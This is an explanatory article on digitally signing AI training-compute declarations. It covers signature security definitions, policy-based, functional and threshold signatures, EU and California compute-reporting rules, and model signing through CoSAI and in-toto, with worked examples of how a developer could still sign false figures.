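# Signed statements about AI training compute: who can be allowed to sign, and what a signature can guarantee

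## Digital signatures and declarations of training compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Lawmakers in the European Union and California use training compute to decide which models fall under their strictest rules, because it roughly tracks how capable a model is and developers can estimate it before training begins. A declaration of training compute states the figure, with enough detail to tie it to a particular model and set of machines.

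Developers currently report their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical means of checking it. One proposed remedy is for developers and others to digitally sign these declarations. A cloud provider could sign for the machines it rents out, an auditor for the records it has inspected, and a chip for the computation it performs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses hardware that would issue verifiable reports of the amount of compute used.

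### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature scheme has three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a matching public verification key. Signing takes the signing key and a message and produces a short string, the signature. Verification takes the verification key, the message and the signature, and accepts or rejects. Anyone can run verification, since it needs no secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the idea in 1976, and in 1988 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest gave the definition of security that cryptographers still use, unforgeability under chosen-message attack.

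The definition is a game between an attacker and an honest signer. The signer generates a key pair and publishes the verification key. The attacker picks any message it likes and receives a valid signature on it, then picks another in the light of what it has seen, and so on for as long as it can afford. At the end it must produce a new message m* and a signature σ* that verification accepts. The scheme is secure if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time has only a negligible chance of success:

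Pr[ V(pk, m*, σ*) = accept and m* ∉ Q ] ≤ negl(n)

Here V is the verification algorithm, pk is the verification key, Q is the set of messages that the signer signed during the game, and n is the security parameter, which in practice sets the length of the keys. The term negl(n) is a function that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in n. A forgery counts even if the message m* is meaningless. A competitor who has collected every declaration a company ever signed therefore cannot change one digit in any of them without the signature failing verification.

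A valid signature shows that a holder of the signing key signed exactly these bytes. A thief who copies the key can also produce valid signatures, so issuers need a way to revoke keys. Declarations need a fixed format, because "4.2e24" and "4.20e24" mean the same to a reader but are different messages to the algorithm. They also need a date or a serial number, because an old signature stays valid and someone could present an old declaration as new. A valid signature does not show that the declared figure is true. The attacker in the game that defines forgery is an outsider, so the definition does not cover a developer that signs a false figure with its own key.

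A verification key is just a long number, so the verifier needs a reason to believe it belongs to a particular company. That reason can be a certificate, which is a signed message in which an authority states that a given verification key belongs to a given party, usually until a given date. The verifier then has to trust the authority's key instead of collecting every other party's key in person. In a compute regime, the authority could be a regulator, and the parties it certifies would be the authorised signers.

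Declarations also have to refer to files too large to include, such as a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which may fill 140 gigabytes. A declaration can include a hash of the file instead. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 standard, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Signing the hash therefore commits the signer to every byte of the file.

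A commitment also uses a hash, to fix a file's contents without revealing them. A plain hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the contents, because anyone with a copy of a public dataset can hash it and recognise the result. Mixing a secret random string into the input prevents this. The developer publishes the hash now and can later "open" the commitment by showing an auditor the dataset and the random string, but cannot open it with a different dataset.

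With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does not have to open the commitment. The prover wants to convince a verifier of a public statement x and holds supporting data w, called the witness, that satisfies a rule R(x, w). For a compute declaration, x might be the declared figures and w the full training log. A prover with a valid witness can always convince the verifier, and a prover without one has only a negligible chance of doing so. The verifier learns only that the prover knows such a witness. The proof does not establish that the log records something that took place on real chips, because the rule only compares data with data.

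### One declaration, counted in two ways

Consider an invented developer that trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which such models divide text. It does so over 30 days in June 2026, on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips at a data centre called Site A. The declaration that it signs reads in full:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Site | Site A |
| Month | June 2026 |
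| Parameters | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion |
| Training compute | 4.2×10^24 FLOP |
| Hash of the weights | 9c41…e07b |
| Hash of the dataset | 3fd8…52a6 |

The compute figure can come from either of two methods, both of which appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One works from the model. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, training costs about six operations per parameter per token: two to run the token forward through the network and four to work backwards and compute the corrections. With P parameters and D tokens,

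C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (70×10^9) × (10×10^12) = 4.2×10^24 FLOP.

The other method works from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips N, the duration L in seconds, the peak speed H of one chip, and the utilisation U, the share of that peak which the run achieved. The Commission puts the H100 at 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second. If the run achieved 40%, then

C = N × L × H × U = 4,096 × 2,592,000 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.2×10^24 FLOP.

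The agreement between the two counts is less reassuring than it looks, because an inspector can count chips and days and read the peak speed off the data sheet, but the utilisation normally comes from the developer. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the model-based count by the theoretical maximum, in which case the hardware count only repeats the model count in another form. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would give Site A 5.25×10^24 FLOP, a quarter more than the declaration. Without a utilisation figure, the hardware count gives only an upper limit. A month at Site A comes to 2.95 million GPU-hours (one chip in use for one hour, whatever it computes), or 1.05×10^25 FLOP at 100% utilisation, which no real run reaches. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, makes the same point about customers.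 An estimate of all the compute a customer used is an upper bound on any single job, even if the provider does not know what the job was.

The token count, D, also doesn't show how much of the data was repeated, because it counts a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model passes 164 times over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens. The invented developer could have done much the same. Its token count and dataset hash would both be correct, but a reader who assumed the hash covered 10 trillion different tokens would overestimate the dataset's size by a factor of more than a hundred.

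### What counts as training compute

Both formulas depend on where training begins and ends, and people disagree about that. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but it lists many exceptions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for such rules, the first of which is to count everything the developer spends upstream of the final system. They worry that once a threshold matters, developers have a reason to game it by moving work into uncounted categories.

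A declaration can leave out compute used on discarded experiments. Suppose the developer started with a run on the same 4,096 chips in May, but it went wrong after ten days and the developer discarded the result. At 40% utilisation, that run used 1.4×10^24 FLOP. The Commission excludes compute that helped only through lessons learnt by humans, so the declared figure would stay at 4.2×10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues object to excluding discarded branches of development, though they concede that basic research, whose results may feed into several later models, is a grey area under any rule.

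Synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another, raises the count. Under the Commission's rules, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation behind all 100. Suppose that one trillion of the developer's ten trillion tokens came from its own older model, also with 70 billion parameters, and that the developer kept one sample in ten. The older model then generated ten trillion tokens at about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 1.4×10^24 FLOP and brings the correct total to 5.6×10^24. But the Commission exempts the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, so the developer could remove the addition by publishing the data. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but would let regulators count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months.

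The largest gap concerns distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a bigger "teacher". If the teacher took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, then the 70-billion-parameter model owes much of its ability to computation that its declaration omits. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training compute. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which it was partly distilled. They also cited the Commission's draft guidelines in support, but the final guidelines exempt the compute used to train a parent model. Of the teacher's compute, only the part used to generate non-public training data still counts. Casper and colleagues seem to be right, since the exemption covers exactly those models that are more capable than their compute figures suggest. The usual objection is that a developer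 that learns from another company's model may have no way of knowing how much compute was used to train it. But that is a reason to accept estimates, which their principles allow, and it hardly applies to a developer that trained the teacher itself.

After the main run, developers post-train a model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The Commission treats all such later work by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the compute it uses adds to the model's total. The Site A declaration covers only one run in one month. Its June signature will still verify in December, even though the model's total compute may be much higher by then.

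Even where the rules are clear, the Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes accurate to within 30%, so a declared 4.2×10^24 is compatible with a true value between about 2.9×10^24 and 5.5×10^24. Casper and colleagues accept estimates too, but they would require an itemised report giving, for each activity, a description, the calculation, the resulting compute, and a justification for every estimate or exemption. This would suit signing better than a single total, because a computer could check that the items add up and an auditor could dispute one item without rejecting the rest.

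### Who must declare compute today

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official text as of 27 July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers allocate compute in advance, this duty can arise before training starts. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for the figure in FLOP to two significant digits, with a description of how the provider estimated it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had enforcement powers, including the power to request information and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

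At 4.2×10^24 FLOP, the invented model is below the 10^25 threshold, so its provider does not have to notify the Commission. But the Commission generally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. This model exceeds that level, so its provider must keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. Counting the hypothetical teacher's compute would put the total well over 10^25 FLOP.

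Article 52 does not require a cryptographic signature. The European Commission has providers file their notifications through EU SEND, a document platform that it says ensures the integrity and authenticity of what they send. In July 2026 the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which requires documents sent digitally to carry a qualified electronic signature, the EU's highest grade, backed by a certificate from a supervised issuer. If the Commission cannot verify the signature, it treats the document as never received. But the regulation covers evaluations of models and proceedings that may end in a fine, and does not mention the notification of compute. Even where the regulation applies, the signature identifies the sender but does not show that the figures are correct.

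California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it does not have to include the compute figure that brought the developer under the law, or a cryptographic signature. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, with the aim of making them verifiable by parties other than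 the developer.

Neither statute specifies what a signed compute declaration should look like, so designers of signing schemes have to answer three questions: which people, companies or devices hold a key that verifiers will accept, what a valid signature guarantees, and how a signer could still mislead. An ordinary signature with a certificate limits who can sign the Site A declaration to the certified developer, or someone who has stolen its key. But it guarantees little about the declaration's contents. The developer could change 4.2×10^24 to 4.2×10^23, leave the parameter and token counts unchanged, and sign the result. The signature would still verify, even though the stated compute would contradict those counts.

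## Policy-based signatures: keys that sign only permitted statements

A policy-based signature scheme would stop the developer from signing that contradictory declaration. An authority issues each signing key for a particular policy, and the key produces valid signatures only on messages that satisfy the policy. Bellare and Fuchsbauer introduced these schemes with companies in mind in *Policy-Based Signatures* (2014). All employees of a company sign under one public key, but each employee's key restricts her to the documents her position allows. A customer who receives a signed contract learns that someone entitled to sign it did so, but not who signed it or what else that person may sign.

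### The policy checker and the four algorithms

The scheme consists of four algorithms:

- Setup produces public parameters pp, which everyone may know, and a master secret key msk, which the authority keeps.
- KeyGen takes msk and a policy p and produces a signing key for p.
- Sign takes that key, a message m and a witness w, and produces a signature σ.
- Verify takes pp, m and σ, and accepts or rejects.

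Verify does not need the policy or any of the signer's keys. A program called the policy checker, PC, defines which messages a policy permits. It takes a policy p, a message m and a witness w, and p permits m if PC((p, m), w) = 1 for some w.

Suppose the regulator issues the developer from the running example a key for 2026. The policy checker could return 1 if the declaration meets four conditions:

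1. The site is Site A.
2. The month is in 2026.
3. C = 6 × P × D, to two significant digits.
4. C < 10^25 FLOP.

Anyone can test these conditions on the declaration alone, so the witness is empty. Other rules need a witness. For example, the regulator might add a field for the hash of the training log and require the token count D to equal the total number of tokens recorded in that log. A reader who has only the declaration cannot test this, but the developer can, using the log as the witness.

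Bellare and Fuchsbauer allow any policy that a computer can check in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) once it has the witness. This class, called NP, covers almost any rule a programmer can write down, provided the rule refers only to the policy, the message and the witness.

### What the security definitions guarantee

Unforgeability is again defined by a game. The attacker can ask a challenger to create keys for any policies, sign messages with those keys, and hand over some of the keys. This last request models dishonest insiders who pool their keys. To win, the attacker must produce a valid signature on a message m* that none of the keys it obtained permits and that the challenger never signed for it. For example, suppose one key permits declarations for Site A up to 10^25 FLOP and another permits declarations for Site B up to 10^26 FLOP. Someone who holds both keys still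 cannot sign a declaration of 5×10^25 FLOP for Site A, because neither policy permits it.

This definition has a gap when a policy uses a witness, because it requires only that a suitable witness exist. For the training log rule, one almost always does. There are far more possible logs than 32-byte hashes, so for practically any hash, some log has that hash and whatever token count the developer likes, even though nobody could find it. Read literally, the policy would then permit every declaration with consistent arithmetic, and unforgeability would guarantee nothing about the log. Bellare and Fuchsbauer make the related point that in general nobody can efficiently decide whether an attacker has won the game, because that requires deciding whether a witness exists.

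They therefore define a stronger property, extractability, which requires an algorithm that can use a secret trapdoor to recover a policy and a witness from any valid signature the attacker produces. The attacker wins if it holds no key for the recovered policy or if the recovered witness fails the check, and both conditions are quick to test. For the log rule, extractability means the signer must actually have had a log with the declared hash and token count.

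Privacy also has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, indistinguishability, the attacker knows even the master secret key. The attacker chooses a message and two policies that both permit it, receives a key for each policy and one signature, and must guess which key made the signature. If the attacker can do no better than chance, then nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same key either. But the test guarantees no privacy when only one policy permits the message, as would happen if only one developer held a key for Site A. In that case, a scheme could pass even if it included the whole policy in the signature.

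The stronger form, simulatability, rules this out. It requires that a simulator with a trapdoor, but without the signing key, policy or witness, can produce signatures that nobody can distinguish from real ones. Real signatures therefore cannot reveal the policy or the witness. Bellare and Fuchsbauer prove that simulatability implies indistinguishability, and that simulatability and extractability together imply unforgeability. Only the policy's length can leak, so they assume that all policies have the same length.

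### Building the scheme from a signature and a proof

Bellare and Fuchsbauer give two constructions that work for every policy in NP. The simpler one needs an ordinary signature scheme and a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, which the prover sends as a single string, with no messages from the verifier.

1. In Setup, the authority generates an ordinary key pair, with verification key mvk and signing key msk, and a reference string that the proof system needs. It publishes mvk and the reference string.
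2. In KeyGen, the authority signs the policy p with msk. The resulting signature c, together with p, is the developer's signing key.
3. In Sign, the developer writes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows values p, c and w such that c is a valid signature on p under mvk, and PC((p, m), w) = 1. This proof is the signature on m.
4. In Verify, anyone checks the proof against mvk, the reference string and m.

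For the Site A declaration, p is the text of the four conditions and c is the regulator's signature on that text. The public sees the declaration and a proof. If the developer changes 4.2×10^24 to 4.2×10^23 but not the token count, the third condition fails and the developer has no true statement to prove. To sign the altered declaration, it would have to forge the regulator's signature on a laxer policy or break the proof system.

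The proof system must be simulation-extractable, meaning that someone who has seen many proofs, including fake ones made with the trapdoor, still cannot produce a new proof without knowing a witness for it. Without this property, an attacker might be able to turn a proof about one declaration into a proof about another.

Nobody should have the trapdoor in normal operation. But the party that runs Setup could generate one along with the reference string, and nobody else could tell from the published values. That party could then extract the policy and the witness from every signature. This matters little when a company issues keys to its own staff. When a regulator runs Setup and a developer's witness is a confidential training log, though, the developer has to trust the regulator not to keep a trapdoor. The developer might reasonably insist that several independent parties generate the string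 together.

The other general construction uses more basic tools. The signer encrypts the policy, the authority's signature and the witness, and proves that the ciphertexts contain what they should. The signature is longer than the witness, which is awkward if the witness is a log with millions of lines.

Bellare and Fuchsbauer concede that both constructions are inefficient because they rely on general-purpose proofs. They also give a faster scheme for policies that consist of equations over certain elliptic-curve groups. Their example is a key that signs only documents with a fixed header, such as "Contract with company X". Such a header could fix the site and year of a declaration, but it would not guarantee that the multiplication is correct. The slides for their conference talk, *Policy-based signatures* (Bellare and Fuchsbauer, 2014), still listed practical schemes for specific kinds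 of policy as future work.

### Two false declarations that the Site A key can sign

Now suppose Site A had 12,288 chips, three times as many, and the developer used them in June to train its 70-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens. The correct figure is 6 × (70×10^9) × (30×10^12) = 1.26×10^25 FLOP. The developer's key cannot sign this figure because it exceeds the policy's limit. An honest developer would have to ask the regulator for a key with a higher limit. The main benefit of the limit would be that this request brings the run to the regulator's attention.

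A dishonest developer can declare 10 trillion tokens and 4.2×10^24 FLOP. The site and the month are correct, the multiplication works out, and the total is below the limit, so the key produces a valid signature. The policy makes cheating slightly harder, because the developer has to falsify two fields consistently instead of one. Which fields they falsify also matters, because an inspector who obtained the weights could count the parameters, but the weights contain no record of how many tokens were used in training.

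The developer can also split the run. It saves the weights halfway through, after 15 trillion tokens, and signs two declarations, one with the hash of the halfway weights and one with the hash of the final weights. Each lists 15 trillion tokens and 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Both pass because the policy checker receives one message at a time. The split is harder to expose than the false token count because every number in the two declarations is correct, and the only deception is presenting the second half as a separate run. A field for the starting weights would help if the developer filled it in honestly, but the developer could falsely claim that the second half started from random numbers.

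Private payment systems have dealt with a similar problem and can already enforce spending limits on accounts (Badertscher, Sedaghat and Waldner, 2024, *Unlinkable Policy-Compliant Signatures for Compliant and Decentralized Anonymous Payments*). A customer gains nothing by hiding a payment from the system, because an unrecorded payment moves no money. But a developer can gain by hiding a training run, because the run produces the same model whether or not anyone records it.

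A regulator could still add up the declarations it receives, but the privacy of policy-based signatures can make it hard to know which ones belong together. The declarations for the two halves of the split run both list Site A, so they are easy to match. If the developer had moved to another site for the second half, the regulator could not tell from the signatures that the same developer had signed both.

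### When an ordinary certificate is enough

Bellare and Fuchsbauer remark that certificates solve the problem if the policy can be public. The authority generates a new ordinary key pair for the signer and signs a certificate containing the policy and the public key. The signer attaches this certificate to everything it signs. A verifier checks the certificate, checks the signature, and runs the policy check on the message. These signatures are as hard to forge as those of the more elaborate scheme, but everyone can read the policy and recognise the key. If the policy check requires a witness, the verifier also needs to see the witness.

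For most compute rules, the regulator has no reason to hide the policy. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is law, and the formula 6 × P × D is in the Commission's published guidelines. The four-condition policy for Site A therefore needs only a certificate. The regulator also wants to know which company made a declaration, so the anonymity that protects an employee from her company's customers would be a disadvantage here.

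A full policy-based signature is worth the extra overhead only where the policy or the witness must stay secret. A cloud provider, for instance, might not want competitors to learn from its employees' certificates which sites it runs and how large a job each manager can approve. More often, the secret is a training log, which could show a rival how the developer organised the run. If only the log must stay secret, the developer can sign with an ordinary certified key and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the log satisfies the published rule. The regulator then knows who signed and under which rule, without seeing the log. This seems a better fit for declarations of compute than a policy-based signature.

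### Functional signatures

*Functional Signatures and Pseudorandom Functions*, independent work by Boyle, Goldwasser and Ivan from about the same time, proposed restricting a key by a function instead of a policy. The authority issues a key for a function f. Its holder can take any input x and obtain a valid signature on the output f(x), but cannot sign anything that is not an output of f. Bellare and Fuchsbauer treat this as a special case of their scheme, in which the policy is f and the witness is the input.

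The regulator could choose an f that computes the declaration from a training log. If the log has one line per training step and each step processes 4 million tokens, the log for the Site A run of 10 trillion tokens has 2.5 million lines. The function adds up the tokens, multiplies the sum by six times the number of parameters, and outputs a declaration of 4.2×10^24 FLOP. The developer never enters the compute figure by hand, which eliminates arithmetic mistakes and crude alterations.

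However, the key also signs declarations computed from an invented log. The log of the 30-trillion-token run would have 7.5 million lines. If the developer deletes 5 million of them, f returns a declaration of 10 trillion tokens and 4.2×10^24 FLOP, and the key signs it. Someone can write a log for any total, so f can return any declaration with consistent arithmetic. The functional key therefore excludes exactly the same statements as the condition C = 6 × P × D did.

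Boyle and colleagues give an example in which the input is harder to invent. A digital camera signs its photos, and photo-editing software holds a key that can sign permitted edits, such as a change of colour scale, but not a merger of two pictures. The assurance comes from the camera, which signed the original before the software received it. A training log would need an equivalent, such as lines signed by the machines as they worked. Extractability matters here too, because a valid camera signature exists for every conceivable picture, even if only the camera can compute it. A definition that required only that a suitable input exist would therefore permit every picture.

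The simplest functional scheme needs very little cryptography. The authority creates a fresh key pair for the holder and signs the function f together with the new public key. The holder signs the input x with the new key and attaches the authority's certificate. The verifier checks both signatures and computes f(x) for itself. For Site A, this would mean sending all 2.5 million lines to every verifier.

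Boyle and colleagues also show how to hide the function and the input by replacing that signature with a zero-knowledge proof that the signer knows it. With a general-purpose proof, the new signature still grows with the length of the log and the size of f. Its length depends on neither if the proof is a succinct argument of knowledge (SNARK), a type of proof much shorter than the data it concerns.

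They then prove that any functional scheme with signatures this short must contain a succinct argument. Take any rule R(x, w), and issue a single key for the function

f(x, w) = x if R(x, w) = 1, and otherwise no output.

The holder of this key can sign x only if some w satisfies the rule, so a signature on x proves that such a w exists. The proof is short because the scheme's signatures are short, meaning that their length grows more slowly than any fixed power of the combined length of the function's input and output, apart from a factor that depends on the security level.

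This matters because Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs had already shown that the usual kind of security proof, which can run an attacker's program but not inspect it, cannot derive such short arguments from a "falsifiable" assumption, meaning one where anyone who could break it could demonstrate this in an efficient test. Most standard assumptions in cryptography are falsifiable. A designer who wants short functional signatures must therefore accept a less testable assumption, as the SNARK version does, or find a different style of proof. In practice, the Site A log can use a signature that grows with the log and rests on well-understood assumptions, or a short one that rests on less testable assumptions.

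### Other ways to divide the right to sign

In plain policy-based signatures, nobody can trace the signer, not even the authority with its master key. Keys contain no identity either, so a developer could hand its key to another company. *Traceable policy-based signatures and instantiation from lattices* (Xu, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2022) adds the user's identity to the key, so the authority can open a suspicious signature and identify the user to whom the key was issued. Users can still pass on their keys, but the original holder is held responsible for how a key is used. The paper also includes a version based on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers.

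Group signatures let any member of a group sign on its behalf. Outsiders cannot tell which member signed, but a manager with an opening key can. For example, a group of certified cloud providers could report large runs without revealing to the public which provider had which customer, while the regulator kept the opening key. Members can sign whatever they like, so a group signature does not guarantee that the figures are correct. Bellare and Fuchsbauer show how to build a group signature scheme from a policy-based one. Each member encrypts her identity under the manager's key and signs the ciphertext together with the message. The policy in her key requires the ciphertext to contain her identity, and the witness is the randomness used in the encryption. The manager opens a signature by decrypting the ciphertext. Jeudy (2025) reports in *Practical Post-Quantum Signatures for Privacy* that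 billions of devices contain two close relatives of group signatures, EPID and direct anonymous attestation, which let a chip prove that it is genuine without identifying itself. He adds that quantum computers would break most schemes in this family.

With attribute-based signatures, the authority issues keys for attributes such as "accredited auditor" or "licensed in the EU", and anyone whose attributes satisfy a condition can sign. In one version, the signer attaches the condition to the signature, and the verifier sees the condition but not which attributes the signer has. In the other, the authority builds the condition into the key, and the verifier sees the attributes but not the condition. The basic scheme gives no one a way to trace the signer in either version. Bellare and Fuchsbauer object that the verifier still has to judge whether the signer was entitled to make the statement.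 If the condition is "CEO or intern", a valid signature may come from an intern, so the verifier needs to know what interns may sign. The same problem would arise with a declaration signed by "an auditor or a cloud provider" if only auditors may vouch for token counts.

In the scheme from *Policy-Compliant Signatures*, by Badertscher, Matt and Waldner, a signature is valid only if the sender's and recipient's attributes satisfy a joint policy. The sender signs with her own secret key and the recipient's public key. For example, a policy could let a developer sign confidential compute records only for auditors with clearance for the relevant site. The signature hides both parties' attributes, but anyone can link it to the sender's public key. The 2024 version by Badertscher and colleagues removes this link by letting users refresh their public keys without going back to the authority.

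In the original policy-compliant scheme, the authority fixes the policy at setup and must reissue every key to change it. This would be a serious drawback for compute rules, since legislators expect to revise their thresholds. *Updatable Policy-Compliant Signatures* (2024) shows how to change the policy without issuing new keys, but for general policies the only known construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which is very computationally demanding. The alternative requires the sender and recipient to interact when they sign. With public certificates, a regulator could refer to "the threshold in force" and have verifiers look up the current number.

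In the delegatable version of Bellare and Fuchsbauer's scheme, a key holder can create keys for others, adding conditions to her own policy but never removing any. For example, a regulator might give a cloud provider a key for all declarations dated 2026 and below 10^25 FLOP, and the provider could create a key for Site A's manager with the added condition "Site A". If the provider issues keys to two managers for the same site, not even the provider can tell which of them signed. *Delegatable Functional Signatures* (Backes, Meiser and Schröder, 2013) describes a scheme in which the signer chooses a delegate, specifies how the delegate may modify a signed message, and decides whether the delegate may pass this power on. Each delegate has a public key, which the verifier uses along with the authority's.

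*Policy-Based Redactable Set Signatures* (Kissel, 2025) describes a scheme that could be useful for itemised declarations. The signer of a set of items also signs a rule about which items may be removed later. Anyone can then delete items, and the signature stays valid as long as the remaining set obeys the rule. An auditor could sign a full breakdown of a developer's compute and allow the developer to remove commercially sensitive items before publication, but not the total or the name of the site.

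In a threshold signature scheme, any t of n key holders can produce a signature together, and fewer than t cannot. The signature usually verifies under a single public key and does not show which holders took part, although the holders may keep a record. If a valid declaration needed the developer, the cloud provider and an auditor, the developer could not sign the false token count without persuading or deceiving the other two. The benefit therefore depends on what they check before they sign. *Concrete implementation of t-out-of-n threshold lattice signatures* (Gustafsson and Petersson, 2024), a student thesis at Lund University, implements a lattice-based version. Thresholds would also protect the authority's master key, which a thief could use to issue himself a key for any policy.

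### Running times

Researchers have published timings for several schemes related to policy-based signatures. Chen, Meng and colleagues, in *FABS* (2026), timed two fast attribute-based schemes on a desktop computer, and Badertscher and colleagues timed unlinkable policy-compliant signatures on a laptop. The closest scheme in structure is by Frigo and shelat (2024), which lets the holder of a digital identity document prove that an authority signed it, without showing the signature or the rest of the document. It has the same form as the simple construction above, with the identity document in place of the policy. Frigo and shelat report that proving takes 1.2 seconds on a mobile device, and a comparison by eid-privacy (2025) lists 0.68 seconds for verification on a Pixel 6 phone.

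| Scheme | Source | Signing or proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-based, condition in the key, 100 attributes | Chen and colleagues | 0.10 s | 0.13 s |
| Attribute-based, condition in the signature, 100 attributes | Chen and colleagues | 0.26 s | 0.21 s |
| Unlinkable policy-compliant, special policies | Badertscher and colleagues | under 2 s | about 1.6 s |
| Unlinkable policy-compliant, general scheme, 5 attributes | Badertscher and colleagues | 3 s | 4.5 s |
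| Proof of holding a signed identity document | Frigo and shelat; eid-privacy | 1.2 s | 0.68 s |

Some of these schemes slow down quickly as policies grow. In the general policy-compliant scheme, each additional attribute adds about 0.34 seconds to signing and 0.42 seconds to verification, so with a 50-attribute policy, signing would take roughly 18 seconds and verification 23. Its signatures would grow from 42 to about 270 kilobytes. Attribute-based signatures have become much faster. Chen and colleagues ran an older scheme on the same computer as their own, and it took 61.7 seconds to verify a signature with a condition of 100 attributes, nearly 300 times as long as theirs. They still blame inefficiency for the limited use of such signatures in practice.

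A developer that signs one declaration a month could tolerate any of these delays. Frigo and shelat can prove knowledge of an ordinary signature in the widely used ECDSA format in 60 milliseconds, so hiding the regulator's signature on the policy now takes little time. The four conditions for Site A add only a few comparisons and multiplications, so a policy-based signature on that declaration should take seconds at most. Signing under a policy whose witness is a log of 2.5 million lines takes much more computation, because the proof has to cover every line.

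Proofs about signed documents are already moving into public use. In August 2026, the EU's blueprint for age verification (ageverification.dev, 2026) made zero-knowledge proof the mandatory way to present a credential, with the plain document as a fallback. In September 2026, Google gave Longfellow, its library for such proofs, to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe (Shelat, 2026, *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private digital world*). A regulator could therefore build on software that others maintain and inspect.

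Key storage remains a practical obstacle. Companies often keep signing keys in dedicated hardware that produces ordinary signatures and never releases the key. Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram (2021) point out that such keys do not work with existing group signature schemes, which use the secret key in other calculations. The simple policy-based construction has the same problem with the developer's key. The software that computes the proof must be able to read that key, so an intruder or an employee could copy it. The authority can still keep its master key in standard hardware, because issuing a key means making an ordinary signature.

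## Signed bills of materials for models, and public logs of signatures

A developer with an ordinary certified key can sign any statement, so any restriction has to come from whoever checks the signature. This verifier decides in advance which identities it trusts for which kinds of statement, and ignores the rest. Software companies already protect their supply chains this way, and several groups have adapted the method to AI models.

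The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose contributors include Google and NVIDIA. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes an approach in which a model's producer signs claims about the model, and every claim carries the qualification "as attested by identity A". A consumer first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature. If A turns out to have lied, the consumer can stop trusting A.

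### Attestations and model signing

CoSAI recommends writing these claims in the format of in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps in a software supply chain. An in-toto attestation has a subject, which identifies one or more files by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. The signature covers both. The Site A declaration could take this form:

| Part | Content |
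|---|---|
| Subject | The weights file, with hash 9c41…e07b |
| Predicate | Type: training compute. Site A, June 2026, 70 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens, 4.2×10^24 FLOP, dataset hash 3fd8…52a6 |
| Signer | The developer, under a certificate from the regulator |

The regulator might accept predicates of this type only from developers, platforms and auditors on its list. CoSAI has consumers check the signer's identity, then the hashes, then the claim's contents against their own policy. If the regulator's policy included the four conditions from the Site A key, its software would reject the contradictory declaration of 4.2×10^23 FLOP despite its valid signature.

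A model usually consists of several files, including the weights and the configuration. In CoSAI's method, the signer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so verification fails if anyone swaps a file. The signer should do this as soon as training ends, because a signature added only at publication would also cover any changes an insider made in between.

The signer can use a long-lived key that belongs to the organisation. Alternatively, they can log in to Sigstore, an open-source signing service, with an existing account and receive a certificate that lasts only minutes, which leaves little for a thief to steal.

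NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. These signatures show that a file is the one NVIDIA released, but do not record how much compute went into it. Signed claims about a model's origin were still planned for later releases of the signing software when CoSAI's paper came out. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that such an attestation may establish how someone built a file, but does not make the result safe or compliant.

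### A platform that writes the record itself

If the developer writes the predicate of a signed attestation, readers still have to trust the developer. The same is true of most AI bills of materials, which are inventories of the data, software and other components behind a model. *TAIBOM* (2025) describes a format that adds signatures, hashes and timestamps to dataset declarations, which makes later tampering visible but does not prevent a false initial entry. An auditor also can't check the inventory by repeating the training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that the same code and data can produce different weights each time, and that a large run costs too much to repeat. The evidence therefore has to come from a person or system that observed the original run.

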